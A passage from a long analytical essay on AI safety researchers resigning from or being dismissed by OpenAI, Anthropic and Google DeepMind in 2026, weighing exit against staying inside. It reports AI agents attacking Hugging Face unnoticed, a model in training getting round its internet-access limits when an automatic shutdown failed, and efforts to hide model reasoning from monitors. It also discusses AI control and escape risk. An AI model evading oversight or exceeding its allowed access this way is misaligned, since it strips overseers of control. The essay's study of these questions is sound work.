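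Like Turner, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, left over the contract, writing that "Management has lost its moral compass". By August several employees had said publicly that they had resigned over the contract, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind over its military contracts. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she was protesting existing contracts, not a speculative AI apocalypse.

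These resignations changed less than the 2018 protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google abandoned the contract. Fortune (2026) reports that current and former employees think they have since lost much of that leverage because of layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI. Some DeepMind staff turned to a trade union in May, hoping for a say in ethics reviews or even a seat on the board of Google's parent company. A union would address the weakness Turner saw in his own position, because it would not depend on one irreplaceable scientist being willing to leave.

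### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, appeared in The Atlantic on Saturday 3 October, the week he resigned. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes its opening, where he concedes that his announcement has become "something of a cliché".

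Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had defended much the same approach in their answer to Leike in 2024. Robinson granted that OpenAI had thrived on it. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that a method that finds faults by running into them "guarantees periodic failures". He thought these failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

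The argument then depends on whether OpenAI can recover from every failure. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an Israeli report, describes Robinson citing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano had warned that rapid gains in capability could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If that is possible, one of the periodic failures could leave nobody able to fix the safeguards afterwards. A reader who thinks every failure will be as recoverable as the attack on Hugging Face has little reason to accept Robinson's conclusion.

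Robinson gave two examples from OpenAI. The company improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but a model in training later got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. Robinson added that Anthropic had accidentally disabled some of its safeguards through wrong settings. He blamed hurried, improvised work more than any individual's carelessness. OpenAI had already reported both of its incidents, so Robinson, like Hitzig, could support a precise criticism without revealing anything confidential.

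Robinson compared the companies with nuclear power and aviation. Designers of nuclear plants assume that parts will break and people will make mistakes, so they add backups and layers of protection to keep a single error from becoming a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his claim that AI companies operate with "far less redundancy and rigor" than this, although an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any meltdown. In OpenAI's failed shutdown, for example, the automatic protection did not work but people still received the alert. A plant designer would want several more independent layers behind them.

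He demanded that AI companies rely much more on safety experts from other fields. He also demanded that, before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers develop the new science needed to ensure that such systems will make safe choices "when we aren't looking".

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The reply is partly true, since OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer, but only after its agents had attacked another company. Robinson could fairly say that pausing after an accident is the method he was criticising.

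### Whether better engineering would be enough

Robinson's first demand is open to the objection that good engineering practice would not make a superintelligence safe. Redundancy works in a power station because no part is trying to defeat the others. Engineers can estimate how often each part fails and add backups until the chance of all of them failing together is tiny. That calculation breaks down if one cause can defeat every layer, and a system cleverer than its supervisors might get past several safeguards for the same reason it got past the first. Aviation is an awkward model too, since many of its rules were written after crashes, and the industry could learn that way because no single crash ended flying.

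The objection doesn't refute the essay, because Robinson also asked for new science. Nuclear-style discipline would address the failures that have already happened, such as wrong settings and a shutdown that did not trigger. The demand for new science covers a model that is trying to get out, and it is much more radical. If companies must wait for the science before building anything significantly more capable, and nobody knows when it will arrive, he was asking them to halt development of their next generation of models indefinitely. The essay presents this as a matter of culture and expertise, so a casual reader could miss how much development it would stop.

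According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson also considered it next to impossible to fight for a fundamental shift from within OpenAI, because everything there moved so fast. Leike had asked for resources and been refused, but in Robinson's account the obstacle was a constant run of launches that left no time for the argument. Robinson also wrote that people who had succeeded by being extremely confident were unlikely to find the humility that the moment required. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's report on Robinson's exit did not connect it to the dismissals.

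Matias (2026), a researcher who described Robinson as one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knew, wrote that when Robinson decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside", others need to notice and act. Robinson's essay gave them little guidance on how and, as Tom's Hardware points out, did not discuss rules or regulation. Aviation and nuclear power became careful through regulation as well as culture, since regulators can ground an airliner or close a reactor. Magazine readers who agree with Robinson cannot hire nuclear engineers for OpenAI, and he does not suggest a law they could ask for.

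### Zarkesh and the belief in staying ahead

Zarkesh addressed his letter to people whose work depended on Anthropic's belief that it had to stay ahead, and who could act on his criticism without waiting for a law. Coxon had already described this belief and called it a gamble. Zarkesh argued that it had helped speed up the race it was supposed to make safer.

The claim is plausible but hard to prove. Events at Google are some evidence that Anthropic's models make its rivals hurry. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, Axios reported that Google's models were late and that the company faced mounting pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI alone might have caused much of that pressure, and nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic. Still, Anthropic cannot say it has no effect on its competitors' speed when they are struggling to match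 it.

The belief also shaped Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for which safeguards a model needs before Anthropic proceeds. When it introduced the policy in 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back or stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi quotes Nathan Calvin, an outside critic, who complained that the new version abandons "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

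Zarkesh criticised these changes, which are closely connected to his complaint about the race. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop at a certain level of danger wherever it stood among its rivals. If it will pause only when it is well ahead, safety becomes another reason to go faster. Other companies could adopt the same rule, and since they cannot all be far in front, most would never have to stop.

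One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may achieve little except to leave frontier development to others. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, eight other companies signed agreements within a few months. A promise that managers would break under pressure also misleads everyone who relies on it. Turner thought that people who no longer stand by a pledge should say so and explain why, and Anthropic did at least rewrite its policy in public. But employees may have joined the company because of the original promise, and Turner's definition of a principle applies to that promise too. A commitment to stop is most useful when a competitor is close, but the new policy gives Anthropic a reason to carry on in that situation.

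Dario Amodei had answered similar criticism from Calvin that autumn. He listed decisions that had hurt Anthropic, including its support for California's SB 53, the delay of a powerful model called Mythos, and the clash with the Pentagon. Zvi agreed that the damage was considerable. These decisions show that Anthropic sometimes accepts a loss for the sake of caution, but it made them case by case. Calvin's list also included Anthropic's remark after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place", and a company that believes this will find it very hard to let a rival overtake it.

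Zarkesh asked for cooperation between the companies, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. Each could promise to hold back only if the others did too, and would lose much less that way than by making a unilateral promise. Somebody would have to check that all of them were keeping the promise, and lawyers may worry that competitors who agree to delay products are breaking competition law. Amodei had called for coordination in September, so Zarkesh was asking employees to hold their chief executive to a position he had already taken.

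Former colleagues are a small readership, but unlike the public, they can tell whether managers invoke the race when setting launch dates and whether anyone has begun serious talks with OpenAI or Google. They can ask about both at staff meetings, and the most valuable of them can threaten to leave. They are also the people most likely to have heard the argument before and to have a reply ready. Many presumably took their jobs because they thought it better for Anthropic to lead than for someone else to.

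### Speaking at once or waiting

Robinson published within days of resigning, Turner after five weeks and Zarkesh after about three months. Robinson's speed suited a magazine because editors and readers were already paying attention: the second OpenAI incident was only two weeks old, and the White House accord had come four days earlier. But publishing so quickly also kept his essay short. At about 1,270 words, it had little room to explain what a nuclear engineer would change at OpenAI.

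Turner used his five weeks well. He published the proposal in a form that any company could adopt, supplied documents and footnotes, and was careful about what he said of private conversations. His earlier silence did more harm. Throughout the campaign he refused to talk to journalists, even off the record, because he wanted to change Google from inside and to be fair to Dean. His warning that Google would give in became public eleven weeks after it had done so. Some of his colleagues' objections had reached the press by the time Google gave in, but his detailed prediction and his counteroffer had not, and an outside campaign could have used them while the contract was still unsigned.

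The three-month delay let Zarkesh judge the companies on how they behaved after their leaders endorsed a slower pace in September, which Coxon could not do on the day he left. Zarkesh's letter also came after Anthropic's stock market launch on 19 November, so nobody could easily accuse him of trying to spoil the share sale, but investors had to decide whether to buy without reading it. He also missed the weeks in September when politicians and rival executives were responding to Coxon almost daily.

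Waiting probably hurts a writer less with former colleagues than with the public. Newspapers cover a resignation for a few days, but former colleagues still know who he is three months later. Their knowledge of the company stays current as his goes out of date, so they can correct him where things have changed.

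## What influence is lost when safety researchers leave

Zarkesh wrote to his former colleagues because they could still do things he could not, such as asking Anthropic's managers about the race at a staff meeting. Every researcher who resigns gives up some of that access. Its value depends on how much a worried employee can achieve at a company whose leaders do not share the worry, and people who have spent years on AI safety disagree about how much that is.

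### The case for staying

Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure of their goals. In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), he asked how much care companies would take once their systems became dangerous. A very cautious company would keep the chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use below 1%. He doubted that competition would allow this, so he planned for a company in a great hurry that mentions AI risk now and then. Ten of its employees seriously expect its AI systems to work against it, but the company as a whole does not.

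These ten have hardly any power, and Shlegeris thought the company would let them work only if that was easier than firing them. He assumed they would get perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. They could not add any safeguard that slowed their colleagues down, because managers would soon remove it. He still thought that ten thoughtful people could reduce the danger substantially. They could gather concrete evidence that the models misbehave, which might win more support for caution, and install safeguards that cause little disruption and make a model's escape less likely. They could also try to align a model well enough for people to trust it with later work.

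Most people who worry about AI will work elsewhere, and Shlegeris wanted them to help by designing safeguards that the ten insiders could install on a small budget. But a safeguard designed at Redwood protects nobody if the dangerous company has no employee willing to use it, so the first few safety staff at a company are worth far more than the next few dozen. The companies that treat their safety staff worst, and give them most reason to resign, are therefore likely to be the ones where a resignation does the most damage.

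A reader asked whether fewer people should quit in protest. Shlegeris replied that most of the people he had spoken to who had left hadn't quit in protest. They had found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. He usually advised such people to stay if their company had very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to introduce reasonable safeguards that one more would add much less.

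### Whether ten people could do much

Several readers thought Shlegeris had greatly overestimated what the ten could do. Rohin, a commenter who drew on his experience at Google, wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't disturb anyone else's work. A safety researcher who wants to monitor a system must first ask other teams how it works, and those teams have their own deadlines. He put the ten's likely share of computing power at about 0.3%, since managers would see little use in their work, though he thought even that was enough for useful safety work. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, and that OpenAI had not kept that promise.

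Rohin allowed one exception. A small team might be able to check records of what the company's own AI agents had done without getting in anyone's way. Events at OpenAI support his view that such checks are valuable, but cast doubt on whether a small team would be enough. The company had far more than ten people working on safety in July 2026, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face without their developers noticing.

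Both sides agreed that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve little. Some of the ten would need strong political skills, which one defender of the idea called rare among safety researchers. So the departure of a researcher who can persuade a busy product team to accept a safeguard is a much bigger loss to a company than the departure of an equally able researcher who can't.

Another commenter listed ways a company could shut the ten out without dismissing them. It could keep its teams so separate that the ten never learned about the riskiest project. It could decide that people who worry about misaligned AI cause trouble and stop hiring them. Or it could hand so much research to AI systems that only a small trusted group needed to know what was happening. The last would be the most serious, because an employee outside the group would have no more influence than an outsider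 but would still be bound by confidentiality.

### Adopting the company's outlook

People who stay at a company to change it may instead come to share its views. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the majority's opinion and the staff's incentives determine which views seem reasonable at a company. He was not surprised that AI companies conclude that winning the race themselves would be good for humanity, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". An employee can absorb such views from colleagues over several years without any pressure from a manager.

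Many safety researchers stay worried while working at AI companies. Kokotajlo kept his doubts through two years at OpenAI, and Hubinger said publicly that he feared for humanity while he was leading a team at Anthropic. But these cases are known because the researchers spoke up. Someone who joined with the same fears and gradually lost them would have no reason to announce it, so nobody knows how common that is.

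Safety staff may also make a company look more careful than it is. The forum essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticizes job listings from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. One listing called Anthropic "an AI safety and research company", and the essay argues that such descriptions flatter companies that have behaved much less cautiously. A young researcher who sees the listing and the well-known safety researchers already at the company may join on the assumption that someone has checked how careful it is.

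Zvi quotes Miles Brundage as saying he wished he had not helped spread the idea of "iterative deployment", which Robinson criticised, because it became an excuse for sloppiness. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a great success, and that if systems were now too dangerous for it, people had learned this through iterative deployment. Whoever is right, Brundage was a respected insider who had given OpenAI a phrase it could use against its critics for years.

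The objection about respectability is weaker than it first looks. If safety researchers make people trust a company, they can also take away that trust by resigning, and managers who know this have a reason to listen to them. The researchers lose this influence only if everyone can see that they would never leave.

### A drain in numbers

Hirschman feared that an organisation would lose its critics one by one until nobody was left to object. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees want it to slow down. If 15 of them leave, support for slowing down falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85). A manager who surveyed the staff before and after would think they had become much keener on speed, even though nobody had changed their mind.

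Hiring probably makes it worse. If the company fills the 15 posts with people who think as the original staff did, four or five of them will want to slow down, and support will recover only to about 20%. If none of the new hires want to slow down, support will fall to 15%. A commenter on *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, while those inside who care a lot often leave because of the stress. That would put support closer to 15%.

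When researchers leave, the number of people who speak up can fall faster than the number who agree with them. Suppose 30 employees share a concern, but only 12 of them would ever object in a meeting. If 15 of the 30 leave and the most concerned go first, as Hirschman expected, ten of those 12 might be among them. The company would then have two open critics instead of 12, although 13 other employees would still silently agree with them.

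A departure can also win people over, as the flight from East Germany did. But to bring support back to 30%, the people who left in this example would have to persuade 11 of the 70 colleagues who had disagreed with them, which is a lot to expect of a farewell post. Coxon's resignation, which stirred Anthropic's staff more than any other, mostly encouraged people who already shared his opinion. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, quote an Anthropic employee's message to a group chat: "It's what we've all been saying". Another wrote approvingly that Coxon had in effect "taken the group chat public".

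### How many safety researchers OpenAI lost

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that he estimated about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left, a loss of nearly half within months.

Kokotajlo's estimate is rough. He had left in April, so he was counting former colleagues from outside the company. He gave round numbers and did not define safety work, and the total depends heavily on who is included. He also said that some people from the dissolved Superalignment team were still doing similar research on other teams. In its statement to the magazine, OpenAI praised its own record but gave no competing figure.

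Published names suggest that Kokotajlo's estimate of 14 departures was close. In May, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures among people known for their concerns about safety, including Leike and Sutskever. Goldman's article named eight others, including the co-founder John Schulman, for a total of 16. Some of the 16 may fall outside Kokotajlo's definition, since one was a policy researcher. OpenAI had dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking information.

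Even before the 14 left, the group of 30 was a tiny minority of OpenAI, which had about 770 employees in late 2023 and was growing quickly. Its influence came from running tests, knowing how the models behaved and being in the meeting when somebody proposed a launch date, rather than from its size. The percentage who left therefore matters less than whether anyone remains to do each of those things.

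Kokotajlo also told Goldman that the departures were not "a coordinated thing" and that people were "sort of individually giving up". This is probably the least effective way to leave, because someone who leaves alone and without warning has never used the threat of leaving, and each departure makes the next person's threat seem a little more routine.

### What employees have won from inside

Nine months earlier, OpenAI's staff had shown how much influence a coordinated threat to resign could have. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as 80,000 Hours recalled the following month. Within days, more than 700 employees, about 95% of the staff, had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal.

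The threat to leave worked because nearly everyone joined in and the signatories would have lost little by leaving, since Microsoft had offered them jobs. They also made one clear demand, which the board could meet quickly. Many signatories stood to gain if the threat succeeded, because the crisis had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt.

But the staff used this power to bring back the chief executive whom Sutskever and Toner had voted to remove. According to Transformer, Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appear not to have signed the staff letter. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the removal of the directors who had focused on safety "sort of sealed the deal" for him. The strongest use of employee influence in any of these cases therefore left the safety researchers weaker, which shows that employees can have enormous influence over a company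 while the minority worried about safety has none.

In 2018, Google's staff won something closer to what a safety researcher might want. Project Maven used Google's image recognition to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a petition against it, and about a dozen resigned. That June, managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. Google also published its AI principles, including a ban on weapons, but it deleted the ban in 2025.

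Many of the protesters stayed at Google and a few left, and their demand would cost the company little. Maven was reportedly worth around $9 million at first, although managers had hoped for bigger contracts to follow. The protesters' victory didn't stop the programme, because other contractors carried on with the work. The campaign also had some personal consequences. Meredith Whittaker, who had campaigned against Maven, said the following year that Google had told her to give up her outside work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied that it had retaliated against her, and she left that summer.

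The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* launched in July 2026 with over 1,100 signatures from AI company employees. By early September, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of everyone at the frontier companies. If she was right, that was about twice the share of Google employees who signed the Maven petition.

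The signatories asked for the means to slow down the whole industry, a much bigger demand than ending one contract and one that no single employer could grant. They didn't threaten to leave if nothing happened. Fortune wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response, but the summer's incidents explain those pauses better, and both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

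The letter may have mattered more as preparation, because by the time Coxon resigned, executives knew that a sizeable minority of their staff wanted a slower pace. Isaac and Conger report, citing six people, that some employees then urged top executives to pause. Altman told a staff meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but he did not offer to do it alone. Two people told the reporters that the companies feared breaking competition law by agreeing on a pause among themselves.

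### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Wang lost her job on 1 October, along with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Their case shows how much influence safety researchers can have inside a company, and how quickly they can lose it without choosing to leave.

According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on monitoring a model's written chain of thought before they joined OpenAI. They argued that companies should preserve this rare chance to see how an AI system reaches its decisions. In the summer of 2026, they learned of efforts across the industry to build models that would do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

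Balesni posted Ryan Greenblatt's proposal against such designs in a Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood. By August Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he had redacted the company's secrets first.

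Korbak, an OpenAI employee, worked on the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI agreed to let METR, the outside evaluator, investigate it, he complained that METR would not get enough access. The company allowed a limited inquiry and made him its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and its report revealed how large the attack had been. Coxon told the Journal that the report had shocked him, and he resigned days later. Korbak contributed to the most widely read resignation in the field by staying and arguing about access.

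On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Investigators suspected that the three had passed details to Greenblatt and asked them to unlock their phones. They found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

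OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described, but did not say what it was. They also wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

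The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Korbak wrote that managers had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang, by contrast, said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself.

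Outsiders cannot settle why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. A company can have good legal reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal, and a leak of model designs would be serious. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would say it welcomed safety debate whether or not it did, so its statement is not evidence either way. In an earlier case, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 on a pretext, after he had taken security concerns to the board. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shown to three outside researchers.

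Colleagues are affected regardless of who is right. Korbak said that people still at OpenAI had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. The three wrote to the board and its safety committees, asking the company to explain clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, but the assessors it admitted the following month could speak freely with only some employees.

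A researcher deciding whether to resign should therefore not assume that staying would give her years of uninterrupted influence. The company might dismiss her, and that risk is probably highest for people who push hardest. Staying silent lowers the risk, but it also leaves her with little influence to lose by resigning.

### What the leavers had tried first

New York Magazine published interviews on 5 October with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese newsletter's account of the interviews, the eight had mostly known about the dangers before they joined but had since lost trust in the people running the companies.

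Kokotajlo had tried hardest to change things from inside. He said OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing. An employee can argue against a refusal or take it to the board, but when leaders agree and do nothing, she has no decision to appeal and struggles to know when to stop trying. The official Hirschman described, who objects at every meeting and changes nothing, is in much the same position.

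Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, including a period on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He thought OpenAI played down the most extreme risks because it wanted to emphasise AI's benefits, while Anthropic emphasised the risks but needed to believe that its rivals were irresponsible. In his account, both companies' reasoning led them to build a more powerful model, so changing employer gave him new reasons for doing the same work.

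Coxon's attempt was much smaller. He decided to resign after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the plan for the coming year and learning that some people there no longer expected regulation to arrive in time. He seems to have asked about the plan without trying to change it. He described Anthropic as a place where employees wrote essays arguing with one another, and where two people could politely discuss whether the company was about to destroy the world and then end the call. He didn't see these arguments altering the schedule.

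Not everyone who left had a complaint to press. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was concerned about what AI would do to jobs, and according to the newsletter, some of the eight thought research on that subject would go better outside. Some former employees also admit that they didn't object as much as they could have. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, one who had left OpenAI because he distrusted its leaders wrote that its safety policies had not been a significant reason. If they had been, he said, he would have checked what security measures existed and objected to specific failings before leaving. Among the people who resigned in these cases, only Turner has shown in detail that he met that demanding standard.

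### The fear of losing talent

Soon after the three dismissals, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that pressure on AI companies had achieved a lot for little effort. He said that many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and that managers are afraid staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit the people they need. He wanted employees to object loudly and sometimes to resign and speak out. He thought events were moving too quickly to wait for legislation.

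On this argument, leaving and staying support each other, as Hirschman thought they could, because managers who see an occasional resignation know that the next person to object might leave too. OpenAI's 2024 dispute over vested equity fits this argument well. Its staff were furious and hard to replace, and the company gave way within a week.

Wiblin's own recent example is less clear. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary, after winning a case in a single court in Washington, could have halted the training of a dangerous model. The draft would also have overridden most state laws on frontier AI. After it leaked and people attacked it online, Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin urged its employees to keep up the pressure. But staff can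 use their leverage only on decisions they hear about in time, and the secrecy had made it very hard for them to object before the leak. It is also impossible to tell how much of the change came from them.

Safety researchers' leverage is also limited because companies most fear losing the people who build the models, and most of the researchers in these cases studied safety or policy. Google went ahead with its Pentagon contract although Turner and hundreds of others objected. When OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's military work, Altman told them that they did not "get to weigh in" on which operations were good, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He also explained the departures of safety staff by saying that his "vibes" did not fit traditional AI safety, which suggests he was not afraid of losing more of them. If AI systems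 come to do most of the research, as the companies intend, managers will need fewer people and have less reason to fear their leaving, so employees may not have this leverage for long.

### When leaving costs little and when it costs much

Coxon gave up very little inside influence. He had spent a week in safety research at a company with many other safety staff, some of whom publicly agreed with him and stayed. His position fits Shlegeris's exception for Anthropic almost exactly. He would have given up far more by leaving a company with three safety researchers, particularly if he had been the one who checked what its AI agents were doing.

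Researchers also lose little influence by leaving if most of it has already gone. By May 2024 Leike had lost his most powerful ally, and senior managers were routinely refusing his requests for chips. Kokotajlo's leaders had agreed with him but carried on as before. People tend to resign when their objections have stopped working, so much of the influence they appear to lose by resigning was lost months earlier, in unreported meetings.

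When a team leader leaves, however, her team can lose its influence too. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after Leike and Sutskever left, and its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The researchers who stayed had to find places under managers with other priorities. A leader who has decided to leave could at least try to secure a successor and a budget first, while the company still wants something from her.

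The most influence is lost when the person leaving is someone outsiders depend on. If Korbak had resigned in the spring of 2026 over the models that concerned him, OpenAI might still have invited METR in after the attack, but METR's main contact could have been someone who did not mind how little METR saw. This is the best evidence in these cases for the old argument that doubters should stay so that they are there in a crisis. They may not be able to stay much longer than that, since OpenAI dismissed Korbak about five weeks after METR published its report.

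Kokotajlo, by contrast, wished he had left sooner. He told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI and did not regret joining. But he had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and he wished he had "just done it" instead of staying until the following April.

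## How far a public departure adds credibility

A researcher who resigns in public gives up some influence inside her company and hopes outsiders will believe her more readily. Hinton gave much the same warning before and after he left Google, but it became world news only afterwards. Getting attention is easier than being believed, though, and how much a resignation should add to a researcher's credibility depends on who else might have left, and why.

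### Why people believe an expensive act

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree could raise a graduate's pay even if she learned nothing useful. If able people find studying easier than others do, employers can infer that a graduate is able, because the others would have found the degree too much trouble. The degree is a costly signal, an act that people believe because it would be more burdensome for someone pretending than for someone sincere.

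A resignation can make a warning more credible, because a researcher who thinks her company may cause a catastrophe will give up much more to say so than someone who mainly wants attention.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much this could matter, though nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is neglecting a serious danger. If it is, four of every 1,000 researchers there would come to believe so and publicly denounce the company as they left. If it is not, one in 1,000 would do the same by mistake. Either way, another five in 1,000 would leave with a public denunciation for private reasons, such as a grudge or a wish to be famous, as long as they lost nothing by it.

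When researchers give up nothing by leaving, there are nine public departures per 1,000 researchers if the company is neglecting the danger and six if it is not. A given researcher's public departure is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the company is neglecting the danger. A 20% belief that it is doing so means odds of 1 to 4. One public departure multiplies those odds by 1.5, giving 1.5 to 4, or about 27%.

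Now suppose that anyone who criticises the company loses most of their savings. The five opportunists stay quiet, which leaves four public departures if the danger is real and one if it isn't. A public departure is now four times as likely if the danger is real, so the reader's belief rises to 50%. The loss might also deter half of the sincere people, but the signal would be just as strong because the ratio would still be four to one.

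A larger sacrifice could not raise the reader's confidence in the warning above 50%, because only sincere people still leave, and the remaining doubt is whether they are right.

### Somebody will usually resign

The example assumes that the reader was watching a particular researcher before she resigned, but most readers hear of a researcher because she resigned. In a hypothetical company with 2,000 employees, each with a 0.1% chance of resigning publicly for private reasons in a given year, the chance of at least one such resignation that year is about 86% (1 − 0.999^2000).

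If neglect of a serious danger trebled each employee's chance of resigning in protest, the chance of at least one such resignation would rise from 86% to almost 100%, a factor of only about 1.15. A reader who thought such neglect 20% likely, and then learned only that someone had resigned in protest, should therefore raise that estimate to about 22%.

The 0.1% is probably too high, but not wildly so. At least eight people left Google, OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 with a public complaint or warning. Jasmine Wang's guess about the share of staff who signed the letter on pacing implies that the frontier companies employ about 15,000 people, so roughly one in 2,000 left this way. Some of the eight had serious reasons, so the rate for private reasons is lower still. But even at one in 2,000, a company of 2,000 people would have a 63% chance of at least one such departure each year.

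A public resignation is stronger evidence when few people hold the leaver's role. If only five of the 2,000 employees see the results of the most important safety tests, then at the same rates as before, the chance that one of those five resigns publicly is about 0.5% if all is well and 1.5% if it is not. Such a resignation would raise a reader's estimate that something is wrong from 20% to about 43%. This works only if the reader would have named those five in advance, because it is easy to find something special about anybody afterwards. Coxon, for example, had spent years in pretraining and one week in safety research, so a headline writer could choose whichever description sounded more alarming.

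Specific claims make a departure more credible because the person making them risks embarrassment if they are false. Someone who falsely says that a request for chips was refused could be contradicted by everyone who was at the meeting, but nobody can refute a statement that values are under pressure.

Confirmation helps most when it comes from someone with separate knowledge. If a departure that requires little sacrifice is 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real, and a colleague's independent confirmation is four times as likely, the two together are six times as likely and raise a 20% belief in the danger to 60%. The multiplication fails if the colleague is repeating what the leaver told him, or if both of them learned it in the same group chat. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is more independent confirmation than his estimate of the chance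 of extinction, since he and Coxon had read many of the same arguments about extinction.

### Officials who resigned in protest

Governments have a longer record of public resignations than AI companies. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck surveyed American officials who resigned during the twentieth century. They counted as protesters those who criticised the government in a way that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" between six months before leaving and two years after. That definition would include Brundage, who left OpenAI politely and five months later accused it of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

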